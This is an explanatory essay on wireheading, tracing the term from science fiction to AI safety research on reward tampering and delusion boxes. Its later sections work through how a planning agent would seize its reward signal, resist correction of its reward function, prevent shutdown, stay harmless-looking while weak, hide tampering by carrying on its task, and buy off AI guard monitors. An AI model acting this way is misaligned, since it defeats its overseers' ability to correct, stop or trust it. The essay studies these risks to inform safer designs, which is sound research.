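By 1986, Lenat had described an example of the failure in AI and Minsky had given a general warning about it, both without using the word "wirehead". Minsky's warning was entirely about pleasure, which Lenat didn't mention when he described his heuristic.

### From bliss to self-modification

"Wirehead" reached AI through people who took Niven's invention seriously as a plan for humans. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to change human bodies and minds, were interested in a device that would give unlimited happiness. The best known of them on this subject is the British philosopher David Pearce, who argues in his online book *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that biotechnology should abolish suffering.

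Pearce treats wireheading as a real possibility and a rival to this programme. He thinks the usual disgust at it proves little, and he stresses that the pleasure, unlike a drug's, does not fade with use. That claim is too strong, since Olds's septal rats seemed to have had enough after a while. Pearce objects to wireheading on the grounds that people in permanent, uniform bliss would have no reason to do anything, including raise children. A population of wireheads would die out, much as the weak-willed do in Niven's novels. He would rather redesign the brain so that people live in varying degrees of happiness, with enough difference between them to guide what people do.

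*What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead?* (Cannon, 2013) presents wireheading to the reader as an offer. You can soon have intense pleasure for as long as you like, through an implant or wirelessly, without ever tiring of it. A computer will adjust the current so that you always feel more pleasure than any alternative could give you. This wirehead no longer has much in common with Jennison, because the squalor and craving are gone, leaving pure pleasure and a free choice about whether to take it. The offer resembles Robert Nozick's "experience machine" of 1974, a thought experiment about whether people would plug into a device that could give them any experience they wanted.

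In the 1990s, the people who worried about superintelligent machines often belonged to the same small circle as the people who debated human bliss. Eliezer Yudkowsky was among them. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long technical essay for the organisation then called the Singularity Institute, is the strongest candidate for the first AI text to use the word for a machine, though nobody has established that it was the first. The transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s, where readers of Niven discussed AI every week, are a likely place to find an earlier use.

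Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could rewrite its own code. If its goal was to maximize its internal measure of success, it could edit the measure, and nobody would need to implant a wire. He suggested giving the system goals about the outside world and having it evaluate every proposed change to itself by its existing goals. A system with the goal of curing diseases would then leave its measure of success alone, because editing it would cure nobody.

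In this form, the word has a meaning that neither Niven nor Pearce intended. Niven's addict to electric current is harmed by his own habit, and his friends grieve for him. A machine that edits its own score also fails to do work its designers wanted, and it hardly matters to them whether the machine feels anything.

### Counters, thermometers and rats

Steve Omohundro made the argument for stable goals more concrete in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper on the habits he expected any sufficiently advanced AI to develop. One of these is a drive to avoid "counterfeit utility", a phrase the Alignment Forum's glossary later used for its looser sense of wireheading. In making this argument, Omohundro retold the story of Lenat's credit-claiming heuristic, which he called a parasite, and used the word "wireheads" for machines that behave this way.

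Omohundro's main example is a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as it can, and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. It could wirehead by adding to the count without playing. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can either play 100 games and expect to win 60, or spend the time changing the count to a million. If the machine values games won, playing is worth 60 and changing the count is worth nothing. If it values the number in memory, playing is still worth 60 but changing the count is worth a million. Omohundro thought that a machine with a correct idea of chess and winning would value games won, and would work hard to avoid becoming a wirehead because that would harm its goals.

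That depends heavily on the machine having the correct idea. Tyler's *The Wirehead Problem*, an undated essay that draws on both Yudkowsky and Omohundro, splits their solution into two requirements: the agent must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must accurately describe the state it is supposed to bring about. Tyler sees most of the trouble in the second. A superintelligence told to cool the planet by getting the readings on a set of thermometers as low as possible may drop the thermometers into liquid nitrogen. Such an agent can protect its goals perfectly and still wirehead, because its goal is to lower the thermometer readings. Tyler's machine that searches for prime numbers has the same weakness as the chess machine if its goal refers to the counter.

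Tyler also explains why two simpler repairs would probably fail. Blocking the agent's access to its own goals would mean keeping a superintelligence from something it wants. Making it feel revulsion at the thought of changing its goals would only give it a motive to hire someone else to change them.

The essay defines wireheads as agents that have short-circuited their reward systems to get "pleasurable sensations without performing useful tasks". The first half of that phrase comes from Niven and the transhumanists, and the second half is the AI addition. Including the task in the definition lets the word apply to much more than brains. Tyler applies it to counterfeiters and bank robbers, even though a bank robber may get no pleasure from the robbery. He reasons that society uses money to encourage productive work, and these people get the money without doing the work.

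Tyler admits that nobody had proved that a self-modifying machine would keep its goals stable, and that there was little experimental evidence either way. The human example is not reassuring, because although most people work honestly and many refuse drugs, others become addicts or undergo religious conversions that change what they want.

While this debate was going on, formal work on learning agents gave the word a narrower meaning. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it observes, including its reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this with the rat in the Skinner box. In both cases the learner's own action raises its reward. Hibbard calls the analogy precise for agents that learn from reward. Applying "wireheading" to self-deception in agents without a reward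 signal stretches the term, because they have no reward to raise.

The comparison is close, partly because in both cases someone else supplies the shortcut. Olds and Milner gave the rat its lever, and Ring and Orseau put the box in their agent's world. But the experimenters only wanted the rat to press the lever, and they were delighted when it did. An AI that wireheads disappoints its builders because it neglects the job they gave it.

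Hibbard relies on introspection to argue that some agents would refuse the box. He avoids methamphetamine because he can foresee that it would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, and he values them now. This is Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's argument applied to a human instead of a machine. It is weak evidence, since plenty of addicts also cared about their health and families before they started. The example also involves the question of choice that Niven had raised with the dealer's free sample. Hibbard decides without ever having taken the drug, which an agent could do if it planned ahead but not if it learned only by trial and error.

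Hibbard calls Olds and Milner's 1954 report "the original wireheading paper", although they did not use the word and it did not appear in Niven's fiction until well over a decade later. Tyler likewise traces the term to rodents with electrodes and does not mention Niven. Roman Yampolskiy's survey of the problem, *Utility Function Security in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2014), goes further and introduces wireheading as a well-known concept in neuroscience. Neuroscientists had studied the effect for sixty years, but they called it brain stimulation reward or self-stimulation, and the word "wireheading" came from science fiction slang.

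Yampolskiy's survey also shows how far the meaning had spread by then. It covers behaviours ranging from direct stimulation, the machine version of the rat's lever, to an agent replacing its goal with an easier one. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem was still unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, siding with those who doubted many writers' belief that a sufficiently rational machine would decline to wirehead.

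In the same year, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the term to a much larger audience. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses "wireheading" for an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal, and argues that such an AI might go on to consume everything within reach. The older idea of direct brain stimulation also appears in the book, in an example of a superintelligence that makes people happy by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

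## Why would a perfect reward maximiser seize its own reward signal?

A reward maximiser is an idealised agent that plans its actions to receive the most total reward. No real system plans perfectly, and researchers disagree about whether training makes systems aim for reward at all. Theorists study the ideal case because it rules out incompetence as an explanation for failure. If an agent that predicts and plans without error still does the wrong thing, the fault is in its aim, and more intelligence would not fix it.

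### The arithmetic of tampering

At each step, the agent looks at every plan open to it, predicts the rewards, and chooses the plan with the highest value of

V = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …].

R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, as in the dopamine equation.

The formula has no term for where a reward comes from. It adds a 1 that the scoring program puts out for a clean floor, and it also adds a 1 that the agent has typed into memory itself. The designers meant the reward to follow from the work, but V counts any reward that arrives. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, concludes that an agent whose aim depends only on its inputs would, given the chance, replace them with whatever input means maximum reward, regardless of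 the effect on the rest of the world.

Take an agent whose task pays 1 per step, with a discount of 0.95. If it works honestly forever, it expects

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

Somewhere in the building is a console that controls the reward. Getting there takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing. From then on it receives 100 per step, whatever it does. An endless run of 100s is worth 100 × 20 = 2,000 to an agent already standing at the console. From ten steps away, it is worth

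0.95¹⁰ × 2,000 ≈ 0.599 × 2,000 ≈ 1,197.

The agent would choose the console even on much worse terms. It would still leave its work if the console gave a reward of 1.7 per step instead of 100, or if the walk took 89 steps instead of ten. It would also go if the console had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of working, provided it could return to its job after a failure. A short-sighted agent, however, would keep working. With a discount of 0.5, honest work is worth 2 and the console only about 0.2, because rewards eleven steps away hardly count. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent also has nothing to gain by tampering if the reward function already gives the maximum in every state.

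Suppose the agent instead judges the same plans by the reward function as it was before anyone touched the console. That function gives a reward of 1 for each step of work and nothing for anything else, so the 100s don't count. If the agent stops working after it tampers, the plan scores 0. If it goes back to work, it loses only the ten steps it spent travelling, and the plan scores 0.95¹⁰ × 20, or about 12.

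| Plan | Scored by the reward received | Scored by the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 20 | 20 |
| Tamper, then stop working | 1,197 | 0 |
| Tamper, then resume work | 1,197 | 12 |

An agent that uses the right-hand column leaves the console alone, even with no rule against tampering and no guard on the door. Both agents predict the same consequences and differ only in the function they use to score them.

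### The delusion box

The best-known general version of this argument is about agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its surroundings, considers shorter programs more likely, and discards those that don't fit what it has observed. No computer could run it exactly. Dixon-Luinenburg notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

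Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), put a "delusion box" between such an agent and the world. Every action has two parts, an ordinary move and a short program for the box. The program can change anything the world sends before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. For the office robot, the box would be like a screen in front of its camera on which it could show itself any picture it liked.

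They asked which of four agents would use the box. The agents differ mainly in their utility functions, the rules they use to score what happens.

| Agent | What it scores highly | Uses the box? | What it has the box show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward received | Yes | Maximum reward, everything else unchanged |
| Goal seeker | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes | The shortest sequence that meets the goal |
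| Prediction seeker | Correct guesses about its next observation | Yes | Something easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out possible worlds | Not consistently | – |

The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box brings a reward of 1 if the box is real, so doing so is worth at least P. Leaving it alone brings r̄ if the box is real and at most 1 if it isn't, which makes at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

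P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), or P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The agent has to be about 67% sure that the box works before using it if its average reward from honest work is 0.5, and about 91% sure if that average is 0.9. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be, so only getting the maximum reward from honest work would keep it from using the box.

The goal seeker will choose the box at a much lower chance of success, because its score halves with every step of delay. If honest work would reach the goal in ten steps and the box could fake the evidence in three, it will choose the box when the chance of that working is above 1 in 128.

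Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner with a human drug user, but note that the learner can still see the world clearly. Its reward is only one part of what it observes, and it can alter that part alone. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations altogether, which blinds them to the world and makes them more like human users.

The knowledge seeker mostly avoids the box because it can't learn anything about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But an agent that values only learning has no reason to clean an office, which makes their conclusion hard to accept. In simulations for *AIXIjs*, two knowledge seekers that looked for the least predictable observations got stuck on a source of random noise, which never becomes predictable.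 A third, which valued what it learned about the world rather than surprise, explored normally.

The same software shows a reward maximiser taking the shortcut. The agent starts by searching a grid for a dispenser that gives reward. It can plan only six steps ahead, and it searches normally until the square that alters its sensors comes within that range. Then it abandons the dispenser and goes straight to the square. Afterwards every action brings the same enormous reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer useful actions.

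This demonstrates the argument in a running program, but it is weak evidence about anything else. The programmer put the square there, and the agent headed for it before stepping on it, so its model of the grid must already have included what the square does. Ring and Orseau also offer "arguments" for most of their results, not full proofs. A full proof is hardly necessary, because the conclusion follows almost directly from defining success as something the agent receives.

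Hibbard calls the comparison with the rat's lever precise, and the layout is indeed similar, since both the rat and the planner can reach the control that delivers their reward. But Olds's rats had to feel the current before they could learn to work for it, while a perfect planner goes to the console because it predicts that doing so will increase its reward. Also, no one has shown that a rat is trying to maximise whatever the current raises.

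### Locks

The obvious remedy is to keep the agent away from its reward signal, as Africa and Ting recommend. In the console example, a lock that took another 80 steps to break would reduce the value of tampering to about 19.8, just below the 20 for honest work. But this depends on the agent. An agent with a discount of 0.99 would still tamper, because honest work would be worth 100 and the locked console about 4,047. So would an agent that could break the lock in 70 steps.

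Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. They and several others have instead tried to remove the agent's motive for seizing its reward signal, so that it would not do so even if it had access.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should first use its observations to build a model of the world, then score the state of the world according to that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not about what he can currently see. A film on television changes what he sees without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

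In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent watches something that behaves like a coin tossed again every fourth step. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses how the coin will lie at the next step. It also has an override, a simple delusion box, that lets it show itself heads or tails at will. If it keeps watching the real coin, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. With the override always on, it loses track of the coin and averages 0.5, so it leaves the override off. An agent that scored 1 whenever its guess matched what it saw would turn the override on, because it could then score 1 every time.

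Hibbard acknowledges the limits of his argument. He gives examples rather than a proof for agents in general. The agents keep watching because chance events would otherwise make their models outdated. In a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model would not have this reason to keep watching.

The harder problem is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests a function that gives 1 when "John Smith is healthy", with descriptions to help the agent find John Smith and his health in whatever model it builds, but those descriptions may match nothing in the model. Everitt and colleagues add that the way a model represents information can change. If one version represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version represents it as (0.1, 0.9), a utility function that uses those numbers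 would switch to favouring the opposite behaviour.

In his 2013 note, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a fair answer about ignorance, but an agent with an excellent model can still have a goal that refers to the wrong part of it. It might know everything about John Smith and his medical records, but apply "healthy" to the records instead of to Smith. Falsifying them would then count as success, much as cooling the thermometers does for Tyler's climate machine.

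Hibbard also proves that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function if its discount is constant, nothing in the environment can read or change its program, and it makes a change only for a definite gain. The proof applies to any utility function, including one that counts reward received. An agent can therefore keep its utility function unchanged and still use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau make a similar point about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

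### Treating reward as evidence

Handing out reward is easy compared with writing down a utility function for something like human happiness. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep the convenience of reward without the incentive to fake it. Their agent assumes that there is a true utility function it doesn't know, and treats each reward as evidence about that function.

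This achieves nothing by itself, because an agent that controls its sensors can choose its evidence. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess player that assigns a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. Under both hypotheses, a neutral position is worth 0. Given these probabilities, the agent ought to avoid losing. But if it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it becomes certain of the second hypothesis, because only that hypothesis allows a reward of 1 for a loss. The agent then values the loss at 1, so it prefers this plan to a neutral position.

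Their remedy is to restrict the actions that the agent may consider. For any state s, the agent has two ways to predict the reward r. One, B(r | s), comes from what it knows about the world and its own sensors. The other, C(r | s), comes from its beliefs about what is valuable. It may take an action only if, in every state that might result,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every possible r.

For the rigged loss, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the agent is not allowed to choose it. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent then scores its remaining options by its current beliefs about value, without using the reward signal. Losing scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than 0, so the agent keeps playing.

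The agent can still learn under this rule, which Everitt and Hutter illustrate with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like holding up a picture of milk as you open the door.

In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the top reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor was accurate. The method's most attractive feature is that the agent's designers did not have to list the forbidden tricks.

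The two predictions do have to agree whenever the sensors have not been tampered with. One way to ensure this is to work out the beliefs about value from a few states known to be free of tampering. Two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation, but nobody knows how to do this reliably for a rich environment. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The rule still allows some tampering. An agent heading for the neutral position could jam its sensor at 0, since both predictions are already 0, but it would gain nothing.

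A more serious problem arises if one of the candidate utility functions defines the true goal as a high reading on the sensor. Every reading, rigged or not, fits that hypothesis, so no evidence will ever count against it. If the agent gives the hypothesis enough weight at the start, the agent once again has a reason to wirehead.

### How far can an agent trust its reward?

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) addresses the wider problem of an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true reward because of tampering, a software bug or a faulty sensor. In one example, a household robot learns that its reward sensor shorts out under the shower and then gives the highest possible reading.

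The robot might suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward could be the false one. Without some assumption about which readings to trust, no agent can do well in every case. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each possible world with a mirror image. Where the true reward is r in one world, it is 1 − r in the other, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Its worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

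A reward maximiser can still fail under helpful assumptions. Everitt and colleagues let the agent reach any state and stay there, made high rewards common, and allowed at most two corrupt states. They still constructed cases with 100 risky states in which the agent ends up losing 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. Even an agent that tries to maximise the true reward, and uses the observed reward only as evidence, can fail this way because it settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

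The first of two proposed solutions is to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, since a short circuit in the shower does not affect what it hears in the kitchen. The agent can work out a state's true reward if it gets a report from a place known to be safe, or reports from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt. If at most three places are corrupt, reports from seven are enough, because at least four will be right.

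The second approach, called quantilisation, has the agent pick at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some high threshold, rather than go to the state with the highest. If many uncorrupted states have high observed rewards and the shower is the only corrupt state, the agent will probably pick an uncorrupted one. Under the same helpful assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average shortfall is no more than about 0.06 per step.

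Both methods assume that corruption is limited. That is reasonable for a faulty sensor, which gives false readings only in some places, but less so for an agent that has reached the console. Such an agent may have changed every reading it will ever get, and a majority vote among the readings fails if most of them are false.

### When the original function is wrong

In a paper first released in 2019, Everitt and colleagues analysed the approach in the right-hand column of the console table, which they call current-reward-function optimisation. They credit Schmidhuber with what may be the first version, from 2007. An ordinary reward maximiser scores each future state by whatever reward function will be in force when it gets there. The alternative is to score all of them by the function in force now. If S is the state and Θ the settings of the reward function, an agent at step k replaces

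R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

with

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Changing Θ later no longer adds to the sum directly, but it can still affect the sum indirectly, because a changed function will change what the agent does afterwards. An agent that accounts for this expects to stop working once the console is altered, which gives the 0 in the table. An agent that ignores it plans as though it will continue its present task, which gives the 12.

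Both agents leave the console alone, but they behave very differently when the original reward function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues show this with a grid that contains rocks, diamonds, a user, and squares that switch the reward settings. The user wants diamonds, but the original function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user will correct it if the agent comes by.

| Agent | What it does | What it collects |
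|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Switches the settings so that both pay | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, expects its behaviour to change | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Current function, ignores that its behaviour will change | Leaves the switches alone and accepts correction | Diamonds |

The rock collector protects its reward function from everyone, including the person entitled to change it, because its current function gives a low score to a future spent collecting diamonds. It has not tampered with anything to get extra reward. The same calculation that keeps an agent from tampering at the console also gives it a reason to refuse when someone tries to repair its reward function.

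The diamond collector accepts the repair because it is indifferent to whether its function is changed. The drawback is that if reaching the console took no time, this agent would score both tampering and honest work at 20 and have no preference between them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes a similar finding to a 2016 paper by Everitt, Daniel Filan and others, in which an agent may modify itself out of indifference if it does not know the effects. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let users correct it.

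The guarantees for both designs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If people or other machines can inspect the function, the agent may have a reason to rewrite it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate.

Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about an intended reward function that the agent cannot alter. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can to find out what to collect. Everitt and colleagues warn that its incentive to gather information could lead it to interrogate the user by force. It may also dismiss a sound correction if its designers poorly specified how corrections relate to what people want.

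Even with these changes to the reward function's role, an agent can still feed the function false information. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the changes with something like Hibbard's proposal, so that the function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Even then, someone has to write a function that rewards the right thing. An office robot built this way might leave both its program and its camera alone and still push the dirt behind the cabinet, if its function rewards floors with no dirt in sight.

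## Would a machine that seized its reward be harmless?

Owen Jennison, Niven's wired asteroid miner, harms nobody else. He sits grinning in his armchair until he starves. If machines behaved like that, wireheading would be only a nuisance. The office robot would reach its console, stop cleaning and stand by the wall until someone reset it.

Jennison is a poor guide even to how people behave, since he sat still because his killers had cut the cord too short for him to leave the chair. Heath's patient B-19 protested when the staff took his button away, and Portenoy's patient tampered with her device to get more current, so both cared about keeping the supply. Jennison is an even worse guide to machines, because a craving can ruin a person's ability to do anything else, while a high number in a register need not impair a machine's planning.

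### The Lebowski theorem

In 2018, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach gave the hopeful view its best-known wording when he tweeted that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek and presents it as an answer to Nick Bostrom's worry about an AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips at everyone's expense.

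There is a serious argument that a machine that seized its reward would be harmless. Suppose an AI receives reward for each paperclip it makes, and is capable enough to strip a planet for the metal. That plan has thousands of steps, and people would resist many of them. Changing the paperclip count might take only a few lines of code. An AI that could carry out the first plan could surely carry out the second, which would bring the reward sooner and be less likely to fail. If the reward also has a maximum, an AI that already receives it at every step would gain no more from conquest than from doing nothing. The agent in the *AIXIjs* demonstration ended up in this position.

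On this view wireheading is a safeguard, because the machine fails early and with little harm, before anything worse can happen. Designs that remove the motive for tampering, such as those of Hibbard and Everitt, would then remove this safeguard as well.

The first half of the argument is sound for a reward maximiser, which would rather change the count than make the paperclips. But "harder" is misleading, because such an agent has no aversion to effort itself. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, says in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that people feel spending energy is bad, but it's unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent. Effort matters to a reward maximiser only if it reduces its reward or its chance of getting it.

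### Why the signal needs guarding

The larger gap in the argument is that the agent tries to maximize its total reward over many steps. Setting the register to its maximum secures the reward for now, but later rewards depend on the computer still running, the power staying on and nobody resetting the register. If a robot stops cleaning, a technician will come to fix it, and a robot that plans well will expect this. It will therefore compare hacking the reward and sitting still with plans that first prevent the technician from interfering.

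One of the podcast's hosts put Bach's point to Cohen, asking whether we should expect an AI to hack itself before it tries to take over the world, since hacking itself is surely easier. Cohen replied that merely hacking itself is a poor plan for an agent that wants reward for a long time, because people would notice and shut it down. If an agent did it anyway, little harm would follow. Self-hacking therefore works as a safeguard, but only with agents that fail to foresee being shut down.

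An agent might also have reason to misbehave before it has tampered with anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a grizzly bear that performs for fish and then works out where the fish come from. The bear no longer has reason to care about performing, but the people in charge can still stop it. The paper argues that the prospect of seizing the reward later gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive its operators now.

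Amodei and colleagues warn that if a person supplies the reward, the agent may gain by coercing or harming that person. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes this motive for conflict from a wish for more land or metal. An agent that needed only raw materials might be content with the asteroid belt, but one whose reward depends on a computer in Oxford would still care who controlled access to it.

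Besides people, hardware decay and power failures also threaten the signal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a capable wireheading agent would therefore keep acquiring resources, even though its goal looks like one it could fully satisfy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites Bostrom and Omohundro for the remark that stable wireheading "could plausibly require asserting control over all existing infrastructure". The remark appears in an appendix of informal discussion and is a conjecture, not a result.

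### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, turned this reply into an argument with stated assumptions. Their main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The goal is defined correctly because the number is always accurate.

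The agent has to work out where its reward comes from, and two hypotheses fit its observations so far: the reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent works to control what the camera sees and acts on the rest of the world only as a means to that end.

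Cohen sets out all six assumptions in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The right-hand column gives one way each might fail.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | It succeeds without ever modelling where reward comes from |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | Its designers make it judge each plan by the worst plausible outcome |
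| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | It has only ever seen a chessboard |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little | It cares only about the next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
| 5. With enough actions available, it can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out | Engineers confine it physically |
| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | Nobody ever builds an agent that advanced |

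The first four assumptions produce an agent that tampers, but the tampering is catastrophic only if the last two also hold. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human damages the camera. They therefore expect the agent to compete with people for all the energy on Earth and use it to build a fortress around the camera.

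Cohen grants that the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer is simulating chess and scoring me". He expects the assumption to hold for agents that do useful work in the real world, since they must understand cameras and computers anyway. One host suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could conclude that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the "doesn't count" button. Enough such exceptions might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he said he would like people to investigate that.

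Other critics, including Turner, reject the idea that a trained agent would aim for reward. Cohen asks them to imagine an agent that keeps landing in unfamiliar video games and has fifty attempts at each. It can do well only by treating the score as evidence of what it should be doing, which he regards as trying to maximise reward. But a player can learn from the score without valuing points it gets by cheating, so the example doesn't settle the matter. The critics' objection doesn't apply to a perfect reward maximiser, but it may apply to the systems people actually train.

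The second host suggested that the danger might come mainly from the agent's incentive to avoid interruption, which it would have even if it pursued the right goal, rather than from the confusion between box and camera. Cohen conceded that an agent devoted to the number on the box might also seek power to make sure that things went well, but he would count that outcome as good because the box is always right. The objection does show that an agent can resist being switched off without wireheading, but a wireheading agent also has a goal that takes no account of people's welfare.

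The last two assumptions are the hardest to assess, because they concern agents that nobody has built. The hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard. He doubts that agents too weak to take over would cause a similar disaster, because they would expect to be shut off for anything that looked bad. He also has little faith in using other AIs as guards, because if the guards also maximise reward, a stronger agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse.

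In the essay, Cohen assumes that AI of roughly human ability is in use by 2070, and puts the chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe at at least 39 per cent. He reached that figure by adding up deliberately generous odds for every way of avoiding one, including the chance that laws stop people from building the dangerous agents or that nobody ever builds them. The odds are his own judgements. The list of assumptions is more useful than the final figure, because a designer can use it to see what to change.

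### When does sitting still pay?

A ceiling on reward matters less than the Lebowski argument suggests. Without one, the agent can always gain by storing a larger number, which takes more memory. With one, it can't increase the size of each reward, but it can still make the rewards last longer and arrive more reliably. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that can raise its chance of a million years of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If it counts every year equally and would otherwise get nothing, the improvement is worth

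(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × 1,000,000 = 0.9 years of maximum reward.

An agent that was already almost certain of its future would give up most of a year's reward for that.

How far ahead the agent looks makes a much bigger difference. Suppose an agent has seized its signal and receives 1 a year, the maximum, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone shuts it down for good. If it does nothing about this, its future is worth

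1 + 0.99γ + (0.99γ)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99γ),

where γ is its yearly discount. Alternatively, it can spend a year removing the threat. It earns nothing that year and still runs the 1 per cent risk, but is safe from then on. That plan is worth 0.99γ / (1 − γ). The figures are invented, and the plan is certain to work if the agent gets through the year.

| Yearly discount γ | Leaves the threat alone | Spends a year removing it |
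|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 91 | 989 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

The agents in the first two rows act, and the one in the third does not. With a discount factor of 0.999, trying to remove the threat is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 9 per cent, even if failure means immediate shutdown. Below that, the agent does better not to try, so it would look harmless while it was weak.

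An agent might instead count only the reward in its current episode, which lasts a day. A 1 per cent yearly risk is about 0.003 per cent a day, so removing that risk would gain the agent less than three seconds' worth of reward. If it spent the day on a project that takes a year, it would lose the whole day's reward and gain nothing that it counts.

These calculations apply only to an agent that plans. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has never experienced a permanent shutdown and could not learn from one. It might keep a rag over its camera for months without acting against the technician. The *AIXIjs* agent could plan, but nothing in its small grid threatened its reward. An agent in a larger world should also have no reason to guard its reward if it were completely certain that the reward would continue. Cohen suggests that an agent already very sure of its reward would at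 least become wary of untried actions, such as taking its own computer apart.

The office robot may also have an easier way to protect its reward than fighting. It could set the reward to the maximum and carry on cleaning, so that nobody had a reason to look inside it. That would be harmless for as long as cleaning remained the safest way to avoid attention, but a more capable robot might find a better way to protect itself.

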